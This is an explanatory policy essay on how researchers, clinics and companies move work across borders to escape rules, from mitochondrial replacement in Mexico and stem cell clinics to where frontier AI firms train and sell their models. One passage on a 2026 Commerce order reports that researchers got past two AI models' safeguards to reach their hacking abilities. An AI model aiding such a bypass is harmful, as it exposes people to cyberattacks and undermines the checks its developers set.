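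Izpisua Belmonte said that institutions had reviewed the plans before the work began and that the team had consulted outside bioethicists, according to *Researchers generate human-monkey chimeric embryos* (2021). His statement does not distinguish the American review from the Chinese one, so it is unclear which committee could have stopped the experiment. Even so, the team sought criticism before starting, whereas He Jiankui went to Porteus after his trial was under way. Izpisua Belmonte also had a post in California to protect and a paper to place in a leading journal.

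Review did not settle whether the work was right. According to Fierce Biotech's *A controversial breakthrough*, the law professors Henry Greely and Nita Farahany warned that human cells in an embryo could turn into sensitive types such as brain cells. Six weeks after the paper appeared, ISSCR's new guidelines put experiments like this one in Category 1B, which only requires scientists to report them. A team that chose to follow the guidelines exactly could now do the same work with less scrutiny than the Salk team says it had.

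### When the rules held

These are very few cases from which to judge a whole profession. Hwang and He are famous because the rules failed, and a scientist who moved abroad and followed them would leave little record beyond an ethics statement. Published papers are biased the other way, because researchers who ignored the rules are less likely to get into a good journal.

Wanting to publish or get a job seems to help only when somebody can check the work in time. Hwang wanted both and got both, but he controlled what his co-author saw. The Rockefeller and Salk teams worked at institutions whose staff could ask questions before an experiment began. Planning to return home can have the same effect, because the scientist will have to explain the work to a future employer. He Jiankui had already returned home, and his American colleagues could only advise him.

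Colleagues also need a safe place to take their concerns. A member of the University of Pittsburgh wrote to its research integrity officer about Hwang's paper in December 2005, and investigators finished their report on Schatten within about two months. Ryu, who knew far more, took his concerns to a television programme and lost his job. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report suspect genome editing worldwide. Such a channel might have given Mello or Porteus an alternative to a private warning, though a government would still have to be willing to act on the reports.

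Training, guidelines and journals can only be relied on to restrain scientists who depend on other scientists. Start-ups that want to edit embryos for paying parents don't need a journal or a university if they have investors and a country that lets them work.

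## Choosing a country because it permits the procedure

Doctors and companies that sell an unproven procedure directly to patients can do without FDA approval, a grant or journal publication, because the patient pays at the time of treatment. Some choose a country mainly because its law allows the procedure or is not enforced. Clinics have done this with stem cell injections and mitochondrial replacement. Companies that hope to edit embryos have talked about working abroad, but no one has reported any of them doing so.

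### An embryo shipped from New York to Mexico

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. Mitochondrial replacement puts the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria but no chromosomes of its own. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and most of its mitochondria from the donor.

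John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, one at eight months and the other at six years. Zhang's team treated five eggs and got one embryo with the normal number of chromosomes, and a boy was born on 6 April 2016. The birth made news that September, before the team had released any data (Reardon, 2016, *"Three-parent baby" claim raises hopes*).

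Zhang was quoted as saying that the team went to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. But Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano concluded in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (2017) that the team had broken Mexican federal regulations on assisted fertilisation research. They believed that the whole procedure had taken place at New Hope's branch in Guadalajara. Zhang's paper, *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* (2017), then revealed that the team had made the embryo in New York, frozen it and shipped it to Guadalajara for transfer to the mother. According to Gizmodo's *The FDA is cracking down on the doctor*, Zhang split the work because US law barred implanting the embryo and Mexican rules hindered making it.

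The dates complicate this explanation. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual US spending law has stopped the FDA from accepting applications to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA has undergone a heritable change. But the boy was born in April 2016, so the pregnancy must have begun by about the summer of 2015, when Zhang could still have filed an IND, although the FDA might well have refused it. He asked the agency on 22 April 2016, 16 days after the birth, for a meeting about a trial, but by then it could no longer consider such a trial.

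In August 2017 the FDA (2017) wrote to Zhang that the embryo was legally a drug because his team had more than minimally processed the cells. Making it for clinical use required an IND, and exporting it required an exemption that Zhang did not have. Zhang had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique again in the United States for work abroad without the FDA's permission. His company, Darwin Life, was nevertheless advertising the technique for mitochondrial disease and as a "solution to age-related infertility". Zhang told Gizmodo that the price could reach $100,000.

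The letter imposed no fine and was based on what had happened in New York. The FDA would have had much less to object to if Zhang had made the embryo abroad too. Darwin Life later formed a venture with a clinic in Kyiv that could both make and transfer embryos in Ukraine. Zhang and colleagues had already used a related technique on an infertile woman in Guangzhou, China, in 2003, two years after the FDA began requiring applications for such work in the United States. She became pregnant with triplets, none of whom survived, and China banned the technique that year. A journal published the full account 13 years later.

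In the Mexican case, Zhang's team later reported that faulty mitochondrial DNA made up 2.36% to 9.23% of the total in the tissues they tested from the newborn. The boy was healthy at seven months. His parents refused further mitochondrial testing unless it was medically necessary, according to Scientific American's *Genetic Details of Controversial "3-Parent Baby" Revealed*. The consent form described the procedure only superficially and did not mention its risks. Zhang wrote that the parents had received "cautious counselling".

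### Britain's licensed programme

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 after long public consultation. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also licenses British embryo research, gave its only licence for the treatment to a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. The HFEA approves each patient separately, and only where the family has no other option. It had approved 35 patients by July 2025 (HFEA 2025).

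That month the Newcastle team reported eight babies, born to seven women at high risk of passing on serious disease. Counts of the women treated range from 19 to 25, probably because they were taken at different stages of treatment. Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases* reports that eight of 22 women at one stage became pregnant, compared with 16 of 39 who instead had their embryos tested for faulty mitochondria.

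| | Zhang's case | Newcastle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No regulator approved the plan | The HFEA approved each patient |
| Babies reported | 1 | 8 |
| Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the children | 2% to 9% | Undetectable to 16% in blood, up to 20% in urine |
| Comparison group | None | 39 women who had embryo testing |
| Later checks on the children | Parents declined further testing | Doctors continue to follow them |

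The two teams used slightly different methods. Zhang moved the mother's chromosomes before fertilisation, while Newcastle moved both parents' chromosomes just after it. As far as anyone knows, the boy born after treatment in Mexico did no worse than the British children, and his levels of faulty DNA were within their range. But one baby is too few to tell whether an unregulated clinic is more dangerous.

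The clearer difference is in what other doctors and parents could learn. The Newcastle team reported that three of the eight children had health problems, including a disturbed heart rhythm and a form of infant epilepsy, and that all three responded to treatment or recovered. Nobody knows yet whether the technique contributed to these problems, but doctors elsewhere can now watch for them. BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation* notes that the level of faulty DNA could vary between tissues, which makes long-term checks vital. Zhang's patients had a right to refuse such checks, as British parents do, but their refusal meant a greater loss of information because there was only one child and no programme to continue the work.

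Britain was sometimes slow to disclose too. The HFEA confirmed in May 2023 that babies had been born, but it gave only a rough number, and the scientific results took another two years, whereas Zhang published within a year of the birth. The HFEA did have records, though. When an MP asked, it reported that doctors had created 317 embryos and transferred 24, according to BioEdge.

The Jordanian couple could not have used the British programme in 2015, because no clinic had a licence, and they might have lost their chance of a healthy child by waiting. But they might not have qualified anyway. The mother had a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondria, and some women like her can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one with few faulty mitochondria. A British committee would have had to consider that option before approving the riskier procedure.

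### From preventing disease to selling fertility

After the birth, Zhang said that his team would try the technique with women aged 42 to 47, hoping that a younger donor's mitochondria would help older eggs develop. An investigation by *Nature*, summarised in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), found other clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the technique to people with no mitochondrial disease. One in Kyiv, BioTexCom, advertised packages from $7,400. In November 2026 STAT reported that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offered it to patients from abroad.

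The evidence that the procedure helps is very thin. In a 2023 study of 25 women who had already failed to conceive through IVF, six gave birth, a rate of 24%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. The US rate after a first embryo transfer is 26% at ages 35 to 37 and 8% at 41 to 42. Given the women's earlier IVF failures, 24% might be a real improvement, but nobody can tell without a control group. In a 2019 study, also without a control group, one of 30 participants gave birth.

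The risks are uncertain too. Mice bred with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy at birth, but their hearts and muscles deteriorated in adulthood. Researchers don't know whether the same would happen in people. Parents who could pass on a fatal disease might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but infertile couples take the same risk for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

Britain licenses the technique only to prevent disease, so a British clinic that offered it for infertility would be breaking the law. A clinic abroad can present the technique as proven by citing the Newcastle babies, although that programme treated a different problem. Publishing the licensed programme's good results may therefore have inadvertently helped the unlicensed market.

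### Stem cell clinics abroad and at home

Stem cell clinics sell injections for conditions from arthritis to Alzheimer's disease, usually without good evidence that they work, and for years many patients travelled to get them. The XCell-Center, in Cologne and Düsseldorf, treated patients from many countries through a gap in German law that let doctors prepare cells for their own patients without a marketing licence. In August 2010 an 18-month-old boy died of bleeding after doctors there injected cells into his brain. A ten-year-old had nearly died after a similar procedure a few months earlier. The clinic closed in May 2011, after stricter rules on cell treatments removed the gap.

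Some injuries came to light only after patients returned home. An Israeli boy with a rare brain disease received injections of fetal cells in Moscow from 2001, and doctors in Israel later found tumours in his brain and spine. Genetic tests showed that the tumour cells came from donors. In 2016 doctors in Boston described a man who had sought treatment in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke and developed a mass of another person's cells in his spine. In such cases, doctors have to trace a growth to treatment abroad, often years later. A patient who died or stayed abroad would probably never appear in a medical journal.

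American clinics began offering similar procedures without leaving the country. The FDA does not regulate a patient's own cells as a drug if a surgeon removes them and puts them back in the same operation with little processing. Many clinics extracted cells from a patient's fat, injected them elsewhere in the body and argued that this exemption applied. Researchers counted 570 such US clinics in 2016 and 2,754 in 2021.

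In 2015 a Florida clinic treated three women for macular degeneration, an eye disease, and left each with severe vision loss (The Scientist, *Judge Says FDA Can Stop Clinic from Selling Stem Cell Treatments*). A federal judge ruled in June 2019 that the FDA was entitled to an injunction against the company, US Stem Cell. A second case, which the FDA brought against a group of California clinics in 2018, took much longer. A trial judge ruled against the FDA in 2022, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal in October 2025 (AABB, *SCOTUS Declines Stem Cell Case, Upholding FDA Oversight of Cell Therapies*, 2025). *At last* (Foong, 2026) covers the permanent injunction that followed.

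By then the California group had treated thousands of patients, charging $8,900 for one procedure or $41,500 for a course of 12, according to BioNews' *Unproven stem cell treatments*. German authorities stopped the XCell-Center less than a year after a child's death, but the FDA took eight years to get a final order against one group of clinics. A country with strict rules can be permissive in practice if it enforces them slowly enough.

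Clinics may now have even less reason to leave the United States. Since July 2025, Florida has let doctors treat pain, wounds and orthopaedic problems with some stem cell treatments that the FDA has not approved. Federal rules still apply, but Florida doctors no longer risk their state medical licences by offering these treatments within the new law's limits.

### Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. It follows Honduran criminal law but makes most of its own business rules. A company in a regulated field such as medicine can choose to follow the rules of one of several dozen mostly rich countries, or propose its own rules for the zone to approve. It must also carry liability insurance. An insurer has a financial reason to refuse a reckless clinic, but it pays only when an injured patient can show what caused the harm, which is difficult when a treatment's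 side effects might take years to appear.

Próspera's legal position is uncertain. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court found them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera has continued to operate, and its developer is seeking almost $11 billion from Honduras through international arbitration. A patient injured there might not know which court to turn to.

Minicircle, a company based in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in the zone in 2021. Its best-known product is a gene therapy meant to build muscle, which it has sold for about $25,000. Unlimited Bio, which aims to combine several gene therapies against ageing, incorporated there in 2024. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Fattorini (2025, *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging*) that the zone's loose rules help it pursue this goal. Other gene therapy developers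 doubted that the combinations would work.

Neither company has released much evidence. Minicircle has publicised muscle gains from its own small study, which had no placebo group. The US trial registry lists a Phase 1 Minicircle trial, but the entry's number dates from 2025, about four years after the company arrived in Próspera. Anyone treated there in the meantime is unlikely to appear in a public record.

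The FDA could accept data from Próspera on the same terms as data from any other foreign trial. But Minicircle can already charge customers there, so it has less to lose if the FDA rejects its data. Companies that use Australia's lighter route for early trials mostly want approval elsewhere, so a rejection would matter more to them.

### The embryo-editing companies

Several start-ups want to edit the DNA of embryos before pregnancy. One of them, Preventive, has raised about $30 million, and in November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that a founder of Bootstrap Bio suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, and that a founder of Nucleostream raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad. Three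 scientific societies estimated in 2025 that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". The Nucleostream founder thought that a well-funded team could probably do it in one to two years.

| Company | Plans for location | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Reported to be considering the UAE | No reported move |
| Bootstrap Bio | Raised the idea of trials on adults in Próspera | No reported trial |
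| Manhattan Genomics | Wanted to change the US restriction | Closed in March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | Promised to work only in the United States | Testing its method on cells in New York in September 2026 |

Manhattan Genomics closed because of a conflict between its founders, not because of a regulator. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

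These companies have little reason to move yet. The US restriction applies to starting a pregnancy, and no federal law stops a company from using private money to edit embryos it will not implant. American scientists reported doing this with a more precise editing method in June 2026 (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). A company that moved to the UAE now would leave behind staff and laboratories to avoid a rule that does not yet affect its work.

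Embryo editing is also not ready to sell. It often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely test only a few cells before a pregnancy, so an embryo could pass the test and still carry dangerous errors elsewhere. Demand is small for the most defensible use, preventing inherited disease, because most couples at risk can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without the fault. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. A company that needs a larger market would have to offer editing to other couples, or for traits such as height and intelligence, which many genes influence and editing may not be able to change.

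Some companies also need permission to use gene-editing tools. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several of the main methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid changing inheritable human DNA. A licence is a contract, so it would still bind a company that moved abroad, but it would not stop a company that had never signed one from working in a country where the institute has no patent.

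Most of these obstacles could disappear. If editing became reliable, American companies would need either a change in US law or a country that allowed the pregnancies, and both seem possible. The US restriction is part of an annual spending bill, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and IVF could lead to a change. Companies that expect the law to change have a reason to stay in the US and wait. If Congress made the restriction permanent, moving abroad would become more attractive, and judging by Zhang's case, it might require little more than a frozen embryo and a partner clinic.

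Advertisements are a poor guide to how common this practice is. In 2022 a medical tourism website listed seven clinics under headings such as "Designer Babies". Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically modified babies* (2022) reported that the clinics were apparently unaware of the listing, and a Turkish hospital group on the site said the procedure was illegal in Turkey. He Jiankui, the only scientist known to have started pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, did so in his own country and went to prison.

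### Who goes, and who would hear of an injury

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Cross-border reproductive care* (2022) lists access to care, cost, regulation, and privacy or cultural comfort as reasons patients travel. Nobody has a precise count of these patients, so nobody can say how many travel to avoid a ban. Many go to well-run clinics for ordinary IVF. Those who seek an unproven procedure are more likely to have run out of other options, which makes them less likely to question a confident doctor and more willing to pay.

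Permissive places also probably attract an unusually large share of doctors and companies that keep poor records. Providers who hope to sell a treatment later in the United States or Britain will want records that regulators can check, but those who earn money from each procedure can do without them, and careful follow-up might reveal problems that hurt their business. Zhang only partly fits this pattern, since he published his results and asked the FDA for a trial, though only after the birth.

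Safety records depend heavily on where a patient is treated. British fertility clinics report incidents to the HFEA, which also handles complaints and whistleblowers' concerns (HFEA, 2026). The FDA receives reports of harm at American stem cell clinics, including infections, disabilities and deaths, according to KQED's *How a Court Ruling Affects California Stem Cell Clinics*, but clinics that deny they are using a drug have little reason to report anything. For patients treated in Kyiv or Próspera, the main public evidence is a case report by a doctor in the patient's home country or a journalist's investigation. These are more likely to cover dramatic injuries that appear soon after treatment, and they don't show how many patients were unharmed.

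A low number of known injuries in a permissive country is very weak evidence of safety, and comparing it with the number in the better-documented United States could make the more dangerous country look safer. The gap in records is largest for children born after mitochondrial replacement. Many may already have been born without any long-term monitoring, and some effects might not appear until adulthood.

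## Where AI companies incorporate, train and sell, and whose laws apply

An embryo-editing company could escape US law by moving one procedure to a clinic abroad. But a frontier AI company usually has its legal home, offices, data centres and customers in different places, each with its own laws, so if it moves one of them, the laws of the other places still apply.

### The four locations

| Company | Legal home | Headquarters | Best-known training sites | Markets |
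|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | San Francisco | Texas; a site in Abu Dhabi in development | Most countries, not China |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | San Francisco | Indiana | Most countries, not China |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation | London (Alphabet: California) | Google data centres, mostly in the US | Most countries, not China |
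| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Palo Alto, California | Memphis, Tennessee | Most countries |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Menlo Park, California | Ohio; a larger site in Louisiana in development | Most countries, not China |
| Mistral | French company | Paris | Near Paris, plus rented capacity | Mainly Europe, also the US |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company | Hangzhou | China | China; free downloads worldwide |
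| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company | Hangzhou | China; reportedly South-East Asia | China; free downloads worldwide |

The training column is the least certain because companies don't publish full lists of the data centres they use. Anders Woodruff found no good estimates of how each company's computing is divided between countries. But in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research in February 2026, Woodruff judges that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States.

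### Charters and public benefit duties

Where a company incorporates determines what its directors owe to shareholders. Directors of an ordinary corporation work mainly for the shareholders' benefit. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so someone harmed by a model can't use this duty against the company that made it.

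Companies can also drop this duty easily. Elon Musk's xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX. SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two years earlier, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. xAI did not have to move its Memphis data centre for any of these changes.

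OpenAI had much more difficulty changing its legal form because it began as a charity. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets. They obtained commitments on safety, and California's attorney general also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. He used charity law to get that promise, two months before California's AI safety law took effect.

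### State safety laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these companies must report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on the risks of each new model when they release it.

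A company can't avoid New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* by moving its offices. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying a model means making it available to someone else. A company based in Texas or Dubai is therefore covered if it sells access to New Yorkers. SB 53 has no comparable clause, so its reach beyond California is less certain.

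New York's act requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but it applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so it doesn't seem to cover a model that staff build and use only outside the state. The law may therefore miss a company's most capable model, which could be one it hasn't released. A company could then reduce its duties by moving research staff out of New York, even if it kept all its customers there.

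CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 also protects staff who report serious risks, while the RAISE Act doesn't. California's employment law mainly covers people who work in the state, so an employee who transferred to an office in Texas might lose that protection, though the company would still have to publish a safety plan.

Companies have used the threat of departure to oppose stricter rules. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a tougher California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

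The resulting laws give companies little reason to leave. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. These penalties apply only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. A well-funded newcomer that trains a very large model but has few sales must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

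New York is preparing to enforce its law. The state opened a registration website on 10 November and will exempt incident reports from its freedom of information law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The system still depends heavily on companies to report their own problems, much as NIH depended on EcoHealth.

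Illinois will be a better test of whether strict rules drive companies away. Its SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which California and New York considered and dropped. The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If it covers any company with customers in Illinois, a developer could avoid the evaluations only by giving up those customers.

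Companies might also escape state rules without moving. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill with sponsors from both parties would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lobbying for that bill would cost a company far less than moving.

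### What applies in the European market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they trained them. It is a clear example of a deliberate Brussels effect. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there, document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must then test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

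These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The newsletter AI Central reported that EU negotiators agreed in May to delay the act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $900 million, 300 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

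A company can avoid European duties by not selling its model in Europe. The best evidence on how often this happens is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

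The study found 68 delayed or withheld releases across the two markets and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 (82%). Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. If the regulatory share was similar in the EU alone, regulation delayed or prevented about 9% of releases there. This estimate relies on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators when a product isn't ready.

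Most of the trouble came from data protection law, especially over training on personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the study ended before the act became enforceable, so it doesn't show how companies will respond to fines. Euronews (2026) listed the AI Act among the most commonly cited reasons for late launches in Europe, but it was describing technology services in general.

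The delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies held back a public release from either market. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their legal teams and that regulators had clarified the rules. In the most notable delay, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, to European users of its web app 71 days late, but European developers could build on it from the first day.

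These figures measure where companies sold their models and are weak evidence of where they did the work. When Meta withheld some image-reading models from the EU in 2024, it kept its research laboratory in Paris. It did not need to change how it trained those models for everyone else. If a company moved its training from France to the Gulf but kept selling in France, GovAI would count no delay, and the AI Act would still apply.

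European rules have sometimes affected training elsewhere. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator objected. It began training about a year later, with new notices and a way for users to object. The regulator could influence Meta because the people and their data were in Europe, even though most of Meta's computers were not.

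### Chip rules that follow the headquarters

US export law covers advanced chips made with American technology even when they are abroad. Whether a company needs a licence can depend more on where it is headquartered than on where the chips are. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or other places under a US arms embargo have needed a licence for these chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers their subsidiaries elsewhere.

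Enforcement was much less consistent. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broader Biden-era chip rule, which created doubt about the older requirement too. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had used units in places such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed that the older requirement still applied. But according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS's guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using their existing chips until further notice.

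Chinese companies also had the simpler option of renting chips. BIS had advised for years that using a computer remotely was not an export, so a company that couldn't buy a chip in Malaysia could pay a local data centre to use the same chip. News reports in late 2025 described Alibaba and ByteDance training models this way in South-East Asian data centres. This is the clearest case of AI training moving abroad to get round a rule, although the rule was meant to limit China's access to computing power, not to regulate the safety of training.

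The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Because the requirement is attached to the chips, the rule doesn't have to treat remote use as an export.

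Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Even at full rated speed, 760 of these chips would need more than four years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, though they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about five months. The rule should therefore make it very hard to train the largest models on rented chips while still allowing smaller ones. Linked data centres count as one, but a customer might still rent from several unconnected operators. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, so operators will have to check what their customers are running.

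The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This exemption gives American companies a reason to keep their headquarters at home. If Anthropic moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore, it would need a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips, which it would not need if it stayed in San Francisco.

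### Capacity and companies that did move

The largest overseas plans are in the Gulf. OpenAI and partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and xAI later agreed to develop a 500-megawatt site with the Saudi company Humain. Cheap energy and willing investors can explain both plans, and neither company moved its headquarters. Both plans need Washington's approval because the chips require US licences. OpenAI paused a British data centre project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. This is some evidence that rules affect where companies build, though the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of energy costs.

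Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026 under its rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and in April the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo it. Manus had moved most of its work out of China, but its technology and founders came from there, and Beijing still claimed authority over the sale.

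Private companies also restrict access based on ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. A Chinese company that opens a Singapore office can still lose access to American models, as well as American chips.

### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

Woodruff argues that an American AI company almost certainly couldn't move abroad if the president objected. To escape American control, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because a company that still rented computing from Amazon or Microsoft would remain exposed to US orders. Taking its own chips out of the country counts as an export, even without a sale, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress.

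A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Woodruff thinks courts would accept a frontier AI company's departure as such a threat. A court recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs under the same law, but Woodruff's view is unchanged because tariffs, unlike blocks on transactions, are taxes.

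A frontier company also could not secretly take its chips out of the country, because it would have millions to move and a typical smuggling shipment holds a few thousand. It could abandon them and start again abroad, but the US government could press chip makers not to supply it, and major international banks would avoid it to protect their American business. Woodruff concludes that a company that left its assets behind would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead.

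Woodruff also expects the government to use these powers, even against a move to an allied country. Officials of both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. A counterexample is that Washington has let some chips go to China. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would deny licenses for some of these exports and began judging them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Woodruff replies that chip sales bring profits to American firms and that the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back.

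Four months after Woodruff's essay, a Commerce Department order to Anthropic tested part of its argument. The order, issued on 12 June 2026, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and reached their hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice and switched both models off for everyone. The government exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

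The episode supports Woodruff's claim that the executive would act fast and without Congress, but it is weaker support for the claim that the law would hold. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries but applied it to foreigners from all countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order after 18 days. A company leaving for good would have more reason to fight in court, though a freeze on its money could ruin it before a judge ruled.

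The order also gave companies and their customers a new reason to distance themselves from the US government. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### Gradual moves, departing staff and new companies

The argument is weakest against a company that moves abroad without announcing it. It could put each new data centre abroad, hire more researchers in London or Zurich and let its American share shrink. Woodruff expects a backlash to this too, but the government has approved chip exports to the Gulf. It also never enforced the Biden-era chip rule, which would have made companies keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The November rule formally repealed that rule, along with a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Woodruff assumes that taking a company's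 intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but after the repeal the government might need a special order, like the one it sent to Anthropic, to prevent it.

The US government would still control much of the equipment used by a company that moved abroad gradually. Its chip rules cover later changes in who uses a chip, even when the people making the change had no part in the original sale. But these rules are meant to protect America's lead and security, and they don't require a data centre in Abu Dhabi to follow a safety plan. Safety requirements would come mainly from the places where the company sells its models. Between releases, much of the training and internal use could happen outside the reach of New York's law.

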